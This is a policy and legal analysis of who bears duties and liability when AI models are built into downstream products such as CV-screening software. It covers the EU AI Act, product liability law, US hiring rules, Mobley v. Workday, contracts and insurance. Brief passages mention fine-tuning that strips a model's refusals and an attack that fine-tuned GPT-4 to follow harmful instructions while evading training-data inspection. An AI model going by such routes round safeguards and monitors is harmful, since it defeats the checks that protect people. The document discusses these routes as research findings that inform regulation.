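Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition also covers breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A CV-screening product is most likely to cause this last kind of incident, by discriminating unlawfully.

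Under Article 73, the software company would have to report such an incident to the authority of the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the company establishes that its product probably played a part, and no later than 15 days after the company or the employer becomes aware of the incident. The deadlines are shorter for deaths and for infringements that are widespread across the EU. An employer that discovers a serious incident must immediately inform the software company, and then the authority.

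These deadlines suit a crash better than a biased ranking, which may become clear only after months of applications. When the software company sets its triggers for stopping the product, it should also decide which audit result it will report as an incident. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the cause can be hard to establish when a model, its tools and its settings interact. The provider has to investigate, but the Act does not specifically require it to report its findings.

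### How a company becomes the provider of somebody else's system

The division between provider and deployer can change after a product is on the market. Article 25 describes three ways in which another company takes over the provider's duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system. A large employer might offer the CV-screening product to its subsidiaries under its own brand. The two companies can agree in a contract to allocate the duties differently.
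- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which means making a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An employer's programmers might rewrite the scoring instructions so that the product selects staff for redundancy.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. An employer might buy a tool that only makes CVs searchable, then add a program that ranks them.

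The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it still has to help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council specified in 2026 that this help includes, where relevant, sharing enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access, including for testing. In the redundancy example, the software company would have to tell the employer that its text extractor scrambles two-column CVs, and might have to let the employer run its own test files through the extractor.

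The original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This large exception is reasonable for a company that sells a spelling checker and never expected anyone to rank applicants with it. But it also gives every provider of a low-risk product a reason to add such a statement. A customer that ignores the statement then has to assess the product without the documents it needs most, which would leave applicants worse off than if the provider had said nothing.

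The 2026 changes also made breaches of these cooperation duties punishable by fines. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and a software company with a turnover of €4 million up to €120,000.

The software company is already the provider of its own product, so it cannot rely on the help that one provider of a system owes to the next. Its rights against the model developer come from Article 53 and from another part of Article 25, which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 text lists AI models among the things a supplier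 may provide, so the model developer cannot easily argue that the rule covers only makers of software components.

A useful agreement would give the software company notice of new versions, information about known weaknesses to hidden instructions, and access to the old version while the new one is being tested. The company may not get these terms. The Act requires the two companies to agree but does not settle what happens if they disagree about what is necessary, and a developer with thousands of customers will probably offer them all the same terms. A regulator could help by publishing template clauses.

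The rule on written agreements is also hard to apply to open-weight models. It exempts suppliers that publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A company that downloads such a model for its CV-screening product therefore seems to need an agreement with a developer that may not know the company exists. The licence might serve as the agreement, but a licence written for everybody is unlikely to specify what a recruitment company needs.

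### When a recruiter uses a general chatbot

An employer may let its recruiters paste CVs into a general chatbot and ask for a ranking, rather than buy a recruitment product. How the chatbot's maker describes it then largely determines who the provider is.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May. Under the draft, a system that its maker presents as broadly useful counts as high-risk unless the maker consistently limits its use or excludes high-risk uses. This applies in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, as ranking CVs with a chatbot surely is. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising or examples promote the same use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) observes that many providers mention human resources and recruitment in their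 marketing, so a clause in their terms may not be enough to avoid the high-risk classification.

If the chatbot's maker advertises it to recruiters, the maker is the provider of a high-risk system and the employer is only a deployer. If the maker clearly excludes hiring in all its materials, the chatbot is not high-risk when it leaves the maker. An employer that then uses it to rank applicants has arguably changed its purpose and become the provider. The employer would have to run a risk management process, write technical documentation, assess the system's compliance and register it. It would probably get no help from the maker, which could use the exception too because it excluded hiring so clearly.

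| What happens | Who provides the high-risk system | What the earlier supplier owes that provider |
|---|---|---|
| The software company builds its product on a model | Software company | Model documentation and a written agreement |
| An employer licenses the product and follows the instructions | Software company | No change |
| An employer alters the product to select staff for redundancy | Employer | Documentation, known failures and technical access |
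| An employer ranks CVs with a chatbot advertised for recruitment | Chatbot's maker | Model documentation and a written agreement, if it uses another company's model |
| An employer ranks CVs with a chatbot whose maker consistently excludes hiring | Employer, on a plain reading | Probably nothing |

The last case is harsh on a small employer, which may not know that a recruiter's shortcut has made it a provider. It also leaves the duties with the company least able to carry them out. In practice, such an employer should either forbid the use or buy a product made for that purpose.

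Some of this may change. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In its May draft, the Commission also announced separate guidelines on Article 25, with more detailed examples of when each of the three routes applies. In those, the Commission will need to settle whether an employer "modifies" a chatbot's purpose just by typing an unusual request.

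### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

A company that changes the model itself may also take on the duties of a model provider. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as training the original did.

For a rough estimate of the number of calculations, engineers multiply six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens, would have needed

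6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

and a third of that is 2 × 10²⁵. If the software company fine-tunes this model on 5,000 old CVs of 1,500 tokens each, and goes through them three times, the model processes 22.5 million tokens. The calculation is then

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2.25 × 10⁷) = 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations

which is about 740,000 times too little to reach the threshold. Even a modification that used 1% of the original computing power would fall short by a factor of 33.

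A company often cannot find out how much computing power was used to train the original model. If that model has systemic risk, the guidelines then set the threshold at a third of the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes such risk. The software company would still be below that threshold by a factor of more than 100,000. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own modification, including any new training data, unless the modified model has systemic risk, which brings additional duties.

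The test is easy to apply and spares thousands of small companies from paperwork meant for the developers of frontier models. But computing power is a poor measure of how a modification affects safety. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier substantially weakened models' refusals with a tiny fraction of the threshold computing power. This matters less for the CV-screening product, because the software company already has to test and document the whole product as a high-risk system. It matters more for a company that fine-tunes a model for a general writing assistant, which may be neither a high-risk system nor, under this test, a new model.

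### Why the rules are late

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay also covers Articles 25, 26 and 27, so the employer with the chatbot has a year to work out its legal position.

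In the amending Regulation, the European Parliament and Council blame late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for the guidelines on high-risk systems, while more than 110 EU businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause.

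These reasons for delay are stronger for some duties than for others. A small company can reasonably object to paying for a conformity assessment that it may have to repeat once the standard is published. But it can list the people its product could harm, keep logs and tell applicants that software is ranking them without a standard, so lawmakers could have let those duties start on time. Instead, applicants must wait 16 months longer for all the duties to apply because public bodies and standards committees missed their deadlines.

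Some applicants may wait even longer, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, as are the employers that use it. The software company could launch its product in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to new customers. The exemption would probably not last long, because developers withdraw old models and switching to a new one may well count as a significant change. But it gives the company a reason to keep an outdated model for as long as it can, even if a newer one ranks people more fairly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

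Since 2 December 2026, a new rule on applications has prohibited AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaches the rule if it intends its system for this purpose, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaches it only by using a system for that purpose, so a company that makes ordinary advertisements with a poorly protected image generator is not liable for the provider's failure.

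### Who supervises whom

National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It also has sole responsibility for supervising systems that come from the same company or corporate group as their model, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure, courts and products covered by other safety laws.

The software company would therefore answer to a national authority. If the model developer launched a competing product that did the same job, the AI Office would supervise that product instead. The employer would answer to its national authority in both cases. A national authority that suspects a breach in the developer's product can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to reply. If the product handles 10,000 applications a month, it could process another 40,000 in that time.

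The division causes more trouble when the fault lies between the two levels. If scores for applicants with career gaps fall after a model update, the national authority can demand the software company's documents and test its product, but the AI Office is responsible for the model. The software company can complain to the Office about the model's developer. Someone still has to combine the information from both levels, and Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool what authorities already collect.

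They doubt the authorities have enough people for this. In late 2025 the AI Office had 125 staff across all its work, against a goal of 140, while the experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 200 for implementing the Act alone. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earn a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. Germany's draft law planned 100 posts for its national authority. These figures are about a year old, and supervision of high-risk systems has not begun, so there is still time to hire, though the lower salaries will make that harder.

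More broadly, the paper objects that the Act attaches duties to a model or system with a known purpose, whereas an agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions that people give it later. An AI office assistant that sorts email poses little risk to job applicants until an employer connects it to the recruitment mailbox and tells it to reply to applicants. The Commission's draft guidelines partly meet this objection by treating foreseeable uses of a general-purpose system as part of its purpose, but they do not close the information gaps between the companies in the chain.

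It can also be unclear how the law classifies a use of AI, which adds to the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a March 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses. Lawmakers had not yet settled the final text, so the share may be lower now. CV screening was never one of the difficult cases, so a company that ranks applicants will have far less trouble than one that builds an unusual agent.

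Applicants can complain to an authority, but the Act gives them no right to sue for a breach, so they have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

### American rules for developers and for employers

In the United States, separate state laws cover the two ends of the chain. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of them must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act also focuses on large developers.

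Gardhouse and colleagues point out that both laws base their strictest duties on the kind of company that develops a model, rather than on a system's intended use. This avoids disputes about whether a chatbot is "for" recruitment, but it leaves out smaller companies that build highly capable agents. The CV-screening company would have no duties under either law. It would also gain little beyond what developers publish, because neither law gives integrators the kind of technical access that the EU Act now describes.

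The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a software company could not use it to demand test results from a developer, and a job applicant could not rely on it against an employer.

Rules for employers come from states and cities, and they vary widely:

- New York City requires an independent bias audit, no more than a year old, before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools. The employer has to publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity but not by disability, so it could miss a penalty for career gaps caused by illness.
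- Illinois amended its human rights law with effect from January 2026. Employers may not use AI in ways that result in discrimination, and they have to give notice when they use it in recruitment.
- California's civil rights regulations of October 2025 apply existing discrimination law to automated decisions and require employers to keep the related records for four years.

Colorado came closest to the EU's approach. Its 2024 act gave duties to both developers and deployers of systems that make or strongly influence important decisions, including hiring. Developers were to supply documentation, and deployers were to assess the impact of their systems, notify people and offer an appeal. In 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. Employers there should check the law's current text before relying on a summary of the 2024 version.

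If the software company sells to employers in all these places, it might run one broad bias test and write a separate report for each place. That is cheaper than running separate tests, but the broad test has to cover disability and age even where the local audit does not require them.

### Britain's sector regulators

The UK has no general statute like the AI Act. Existing regulators apply existing law to AI in their own fields, so the rules an organisation must follow depend mainly on what it does with a model.

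In finance, for example, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat their customers, relies on its existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI. A bank that uses a language model to help decide who gets a loan must still act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and named senior managers remain accountable for their areas of the business. The bank cannot pass these duties to the model's developer. Since 2025 the FCA has also run AI Live Testing, a programme in which firms try out AI applications in real markets with the regulator's support.

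This approach puts the duty on the organisation that knows its customers and has a supervisor that understands the business. It is harder to apply to the model developer. UK financial regulators have had powers over critical suppliers to the sector since January 2025, but only those the Treasury designates. A bank that uses any other supplier must get the information it needs through its contract.

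The CV-screening product would face less scrutiny because recruitment has no regulator comparable to the FCA. The data protection regulator can examine how an employer uses applicants' information, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can act on discrimination, but neither supervises employers as closely as the FCA supervises banks. An employer in Manchester has the same duty not to discriminate whether it ranks applicants with software or by hand, but it is much less likely than a bank to have a supervisor ask how it tested the software.

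## Who bears the cost when an application causes harm?

A regulator's fine goes to the state, so a job applicant who was wrongly denied an interview gets nothing from it. To get compensation, the applicant has to bring a legal claim, and whom they sue depends on the kind of harm and on what they can prove.

### Four kinds of claim

The table gives the main routes in simplified form. Details differ between countries.

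| Route | Likely defendant | What the claimant must prove | Use to a rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Any company in the chain | A duty of care, a lack of reasonable care, and harm that resulted from it | Limited, because courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial loss |
| Product liability | Software company or model developer | A defect, a kind of damage the law covers, and a link between them | Very limited in the EU |
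| Discrimination law | Employer, and in some places the software company | Worse treatment because of a protected characteristic, or a practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage | The most promising route |
| Consumer law | A company that deals with consumers | A misleading statement, an unfair practice or a broken promise about the product | Little, unless the applicant paid for something such as CV advice |

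In a negligence claim, a model developer can argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. OpenAI is making this argument about its own chatbot, in a lawsuit brought by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's position that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and was not obliged to warn anyone. The argument should be stronger for a developer whose model runs inside another company's product, because that developer sees even less of what users do. It would be much weaker if 20 customers had already reported the same fault.

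A deployer can less easily claim ignorance of what it tells its own customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot on the airline's website had told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, while another page of the site said he could not. Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and it left open whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever supplied the chatbot.

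### When two faults produce one rejection

In many claims, the claimant has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's fault. This test can fail when two components are faulty. Suppose an employer uses an AI model to score CVs and interviews everyone who scores at least 60. One applicant deserves a 62, but the text extractor scrambles the CV, which lowers the score by four points, and the model's bias against career gaps lowers it by another three, to 55. Without the bias the score would have been 58, and without the extraction error it would have been 59. The model developer and the extractor's supplier can each show that the applicant would have missed the interview anyway. Courts have developed exceptions for such cases, but the applicant first needs to know that there were two faults.

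Statistics don't necessarily help an individual applicant either. If the product wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants without a career gap and 8% of those with one, bias may explain half of the wrongful rejections in the second group, but nobody can tell which half. The chance that a particular wrongly rejected applicant in that group lost the interview because of bias is then exactly 50%, just short of the "more likely than not" standard that many civil courts apply.

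Discrimination law is more useful here because a claimant can start from a difference in outcomes between groups. In the EU, once the claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. The claimant still has to find those facts, which are mostly in the logs of the software company and the employer.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case on hiring software is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, filed in February 2023. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and that every one of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

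Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the federal discrimination laws did not cover it. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the United States District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers. But the laws also define "employer" to include an employer's agents. The court held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated to it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates, so it let his claim proceed.

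Judge Rita Lin supported this reading with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it do not know this. The employers did not intend to discriminate, so if the law did not cover the vendor, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. She also saw no legal difference between delegating a decision to software and delegating it to a person.

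The ruling distinguishes software that takes part in the decision from software that only applies an employer's own criteria. On that reasoning, the CV-screening company would be closer to an agent when it scores applicants than when it provides a searchable list. A model developer is less like an agent, because no employer has delegated anything to it directly. A claimant could argue that the CV-screening company passed the task on to the developer, but the ruling did not address that situation.

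The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those of disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the number and timing of the rejections helped make the claim plausible, as did the allegation that Workday trained its systems on biased data. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective claim for age discrimination. That July it included applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product that Workday said it had acquired later. The court has since also allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

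None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break it up. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's arguments:

- Two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
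- For the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that the features scored or screened them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not contain it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

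The last argument is weaker than it looks. Nearly everyone who joins such a lawsuit has been rejected, so their outcomes will look alike whatever the software did. A proper comparison would cover all applicants, including those who got interviews. But the figures show that being rejected by a Workday customer is poor evidence that Workday's AI caused the rejection.

The missing data are a bigger problem. A log of which features scored which applicants would quickly settle the second argument either way. When a vendor never records age, bias is harder to prove, and the vendor itself is less able to find it. The court will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

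An employer can still be liable for discrimination when a claimant sues the vendor of its AI tool. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut has made this explicit with a law, in force since 1 October 2026, that bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

No ruling in 2026 appears to have decided who pays when one company's model causes harm inside another company's application. The closest case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbot app. She also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed to the underlying technology. In May 2025 a Florida federal court let her pursue Google as the maker of a component, among other claims, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, leaving the question unanswered. Google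 must also defend a defamation suit over false statements by its own AI, as reported in Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That case cannot answer the question either, because Google both developed the AI and offered the product.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were careful. It treats software as a product. According to the recitals, the explanatory part of the text, this includes software people use through the cloud, and courts should treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

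The Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers property damage and loss of data, with exceptions for professional use. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. A rejected applicant therefore has no claim under the Directive for the lost interview, and would have to show harm such as medically recognised depression caused by a defect in the product. Other laws on compensation still apply.

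The rules fit physical damage much better. For example, a heating app built on a frontier model might turn off the frost protection while the owner of a flat is away in January, causing a pipe to burst and water to ruin the furniture. The app company is liable for the whole product, including defective components it built in. The model's developer is also liable if a defect in its model made the app defective. The owner can then claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide it between themselves. If the developer is based outside the EU, the owner can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

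The developer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the app or from the app company's instructions to it. Much may therefore depend on the system prompt. If the app company used the prompt to instruct the model to save as much energy as possible and did not mention frost, the developer has a good argument. If the app company clearly prohibited temperatures below five degrees in the prompt and the model set one anyway, the app company has a good argument against the developer.

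A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, including updates, that the manufacturer still controls. If a new model version caused the burst pipe, neither company could rely on the product having been safe when it went on sale.

The case is harder if a chatbot only advises the owner to turn off the frost protection, because according to the recitals, information is not a product. The manufacturer could argue that bad information caused the harm, and the owner could reply that the software that generated it was defective, so courts will have to decide.

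#### Companies that modify a product

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. It can avoid liability if the defect lies in a part it did not change. Whether a modification is substantial depends first on product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, a substantial modification is one that changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and that also creates or increases a hazard.

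Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, want the same companies to count as new providers under the AI Act and as new manufacturers under the Directive. They propose a test that combines computing power with an assessment of whether the modification introduces or increases a risk. The risk assessment is essential because hardly any fine-tuning would reach the Commission's computing threshold.

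#### Getting at the evidence

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. A claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, since a claimant may be unable to interpret long system logs.

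The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant withholds the evidence, if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. It also presumes a defect, a causal link, or both when the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, especially because of technical complexity. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

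In the heating example, the owner might show that the app switched off the frost protection at minus eight degrees. That looks like an obvious malfunction, so the owner would not need to find out whether the model or the code around it caused the failure. The two companies, which have the logs, would have to determine that.

#### When the rules begin

The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their laws. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect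 and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the remaining gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that EU lawmakers were split in October 2026 over whether to bring back AI liability rules.

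### How contracts move the loss

The company that compensates the injured person does not always bear the final cost. A contract between two companies can shift it in four main ways. A warranty is a promise about the product, such as a maximum error rate. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other company's losses from certain claims. A liability cap limits how much one company can recover from the other. An audit right lets a company inspect the other's records or test its product, which can reveal a problem before it causes a loss.

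Standard terms from model developers give integrators little protection against, for example, an applicant's discrimination claim. In 2025, the business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic generally capped liability at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Both companies promised to defend customers against claims that their services infringed intellectual property, but not against discrimination claims. Both also excluded infringement claims that arose from combining the service with other companies' technology, as integrators do.

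The cost can also move from the developer to its customer. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises model providers to require reports and documentation from companies that fine-tune their models, restrict what those companies may change and reserve a right to audit them. It also recommends an indemnity for fines that the provider incurs because of the customer's breach. These terms are reasonable for a provider that has to answer for changes it didn't make. But under them, the developer could audit the software company without having to accept an audit in return.

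Customers of finished AI products can face similar terms. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses from its AI agent, and that the new Directive does not cover lost money either.

To see how these clauses work together, suppose the CV-screening product rejects 40 qualified applicants to one employer because of career gaps caused by disability. A court orders the employer to pay each applicant €10,000, and its legal costs are €100,000, so the total loss is €500,000. The employer pays the software company €30,000 a year. The software company can raise at most €200,000 before it goes bankrupt.

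| Contract between the employer and the software company | Employer bears | Software company bears | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability capped at one year's fees | €470,000 | €30,000 | €0 |
| Full indemnity, no insurance | €300,000 | €200,000 | €0 |
| Full indemnity, insured for €1 million with a €25,000 excess | €0 | €25,000 | €475,000 |

The model developer pays nothing in any of these cases, because it does not promise in its terms that the model treats career gaps fairly. Even if the software company had a valid claim against the developer, a cap of one year's fees, say €60,000, would limit recovery to 12% of the loss.

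The applicants receive the same €400,000 in all three cases, as long as the employer can pay. The contracts affect only which company has a reason to prevent the next loss. The cap gives that reason mainly to the employer, which cannot rewrite the scoring instructions. The full indemnity gives it to the software company, which can rewrite them, but the employer can recover no more than that company's assets and insurance will cover. An employer should therefore ask for proof of insurance as well as an indemnity.

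Under the Directive, a company cannot use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person. Product Law Perspective (2026), a legal publication, therefore advises companies to review their contracts, and to check that their insurance reflects the longer list of liable parties. The app company in the heating example would have to pay the owner of the flat in full, and could then seek a contribution from the model developer under national law. It loses this right if the supplier of the defective software was a small enterprise and the two had agreed in their contract to waive it. This exception can protect a five-person supplier of text extraction software, but the developer of a frontier model is too large to qualify.

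### What insurers cover and exclude

Several kinds of insurance might cover a loss caused by AI. An employer may have employment practices insurance, which typically covers discrimination claims. A software company usually needs professional liability insurance, which covers financial losses that its mistakes cause to customers. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage. Any of these policies may not mention AI, in which case the insurer and the customer may argue about whether AI losses are covered only after one has occurred.

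Insurers have begun to address AI explicitly in their policies, often by excluding it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Claims Journal reported growing interest in AI exclusions in July 2026. A software company that renews its policy without reading the new wording could lose cover it has had for years.

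Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began to offer a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI products that perform worse than expected. To judge whether a product has become worse, the insurer needs a measurement of its initial performance, such as the CV-screening product's rate of wrongful rejections.

The American start-up AIUC combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. This could give a small integrator a clear list of what to test and a financial reason to do it. Unlike an ordinary auditor, a company that both sells the certificate and insures the risk loses money if its standard is too lax. But an insurer cares about losses that lead to claims, so it may reasonably spend more effort on leaked data than on bias against applicants who are unlikely ever to discover it.

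### Does the prospect of paying make companies more careful?

Several US senators have proposed civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, arguing that this would give companies more incentive to prevent harm, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

The argument is sound when a company expects to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the software company has a 10% chance each year of causing the €500,000 loss, and a €40,000 bias test would remove that risk. If the company has agreed to a full indemnity and can afford to pay it, its expected loss is €50,000 a year, so the test is worth the money. Liability also lets the company choose how to reduce the risk, so no official has to decide how a CV-screening product should handle career gaps.

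A company that can lose only €200,000 has an expected loss of €20,000, so the same test costs it more than it saves. This is the usual problem with liability for small firms. Insurance can solve it if the insurer demands the test or charges much more without it, but a company with few assets also has little reason to buy insurance. Employers would have to apply the pressure, and a small employer may not have a lawyer who knows what to ask for.

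Even a rich company has less incentive to prevent harm when many people each lose a little. If affected applicants discover the bias and sue in only one case out of five, the company's expected loss falls from €50,000 to €10,000. Liability works much better for the burst pipe, because the owner will notice a flooded flat. Collective claims such as Mobley's help by combining many small losses, but after almost four years the court in that case has not decided whether any discrimination took place.

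Liability can also discourage a company from looking for problems, because a bias test that finds a gap becomes evidence in a later lawsuit. The Directive reduces this temptation somewhat, since a company that withholds relevant evidence risks a presumption that its product was defective. But a company that never ran the test has nothing to withhold, so legal duties to test are still necessary.

Insurers also have difficulty setting fair premiums, because they need to know how often losses occur and AI products change faster than claims accumulate. If 300 insured products go a year without a claim, the true claim rate could still be close to 1% a year. The fair premium before costs for a loss of €500,000 could then be anything from almost nothing to €5,000, and a new model version might make that range out of date.

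Losses may also occur together. An insurer that covers 100 software companies, each with a 1% chance of a €500,000 loss in a given year, expects to pay €500,000 a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than five claims in one year is less than 0.1%. But if all 100 products run on the same model, and the only danger is a faulty update that affects them all, the insurer faces a 1% chance of paying €50 million at once. It then needs far more capital, even though its average annual loss is the same. It can reduce this risk by asking customers which model they use and limiting how many it insures that depend on the same one.

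Shared records of claims would help with both problems, especially if they included the model version and the cause of each loss. The Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance in the EU by 9 December 2030. Discrimination claims, which matter most for CV screening, fall outside the Directive and so probably outside that report.

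## Should new rules fall on model developers, on downstream firms, or elsewhere?

Liability gives a company with few assets little reason to pay for a bias test, so lawmakers also have to decide whom to regulate before harm occurs. Williams and colleagues set out three options for models that other companies modify. Lawmakers could put duties on the companies that make the changes, require the model's developer to limit the resulting risks, or add no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, which covers claims such as negligence.

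### Three options for modified models

Regulating the companies that modify models would close a loophole. If a developer trains its model to refuse questions about chemical weapons and another company trains the refusals away, a regulator with power over only the developer has to wait for the developer to act. If the rules covered the second company, the regulator could require it to register, test the modified model, replace weakened safeguards and report incidents.

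But there are thousands of these companies. Williams and colleagues expect that some would leave the market and others would ignore the rules if they thought enforcement unlikely. Quality could also fall if every company had to write a safety case, which sets out the reasoning and test results behind a claim that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. There might be too few specialists to help them all, and regulators would have less time to read each case.

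Placing duties on developers would keep the number of regulated companies small. A developer might have to test which modifications would make its model dangerous, monitor fine-tuning, vet customers and leave a safety margin for improvements that others are likely to make. Several developers already do some of this. However, a developer responsible for its customers' changes has a reason to ban changes altogether, or to keep customers' data for long periods. It might also set up a subsidiary to carry out training that the law forbids it to do itself. Monitoring can also fail. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 through its API to follow harmful instructions, using a method that evaded inspection of the training data.

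Guidance needs no legislation, and it lets policymakers try out a requirement before making it compulsory. Courts might also use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care. But relying on tort law puts more of the cost on downstream firms. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*, negligence liability in English law is more likely to fall on application developers and deployers, because it may be hard to show that a model developer could have foreseen a particular use.

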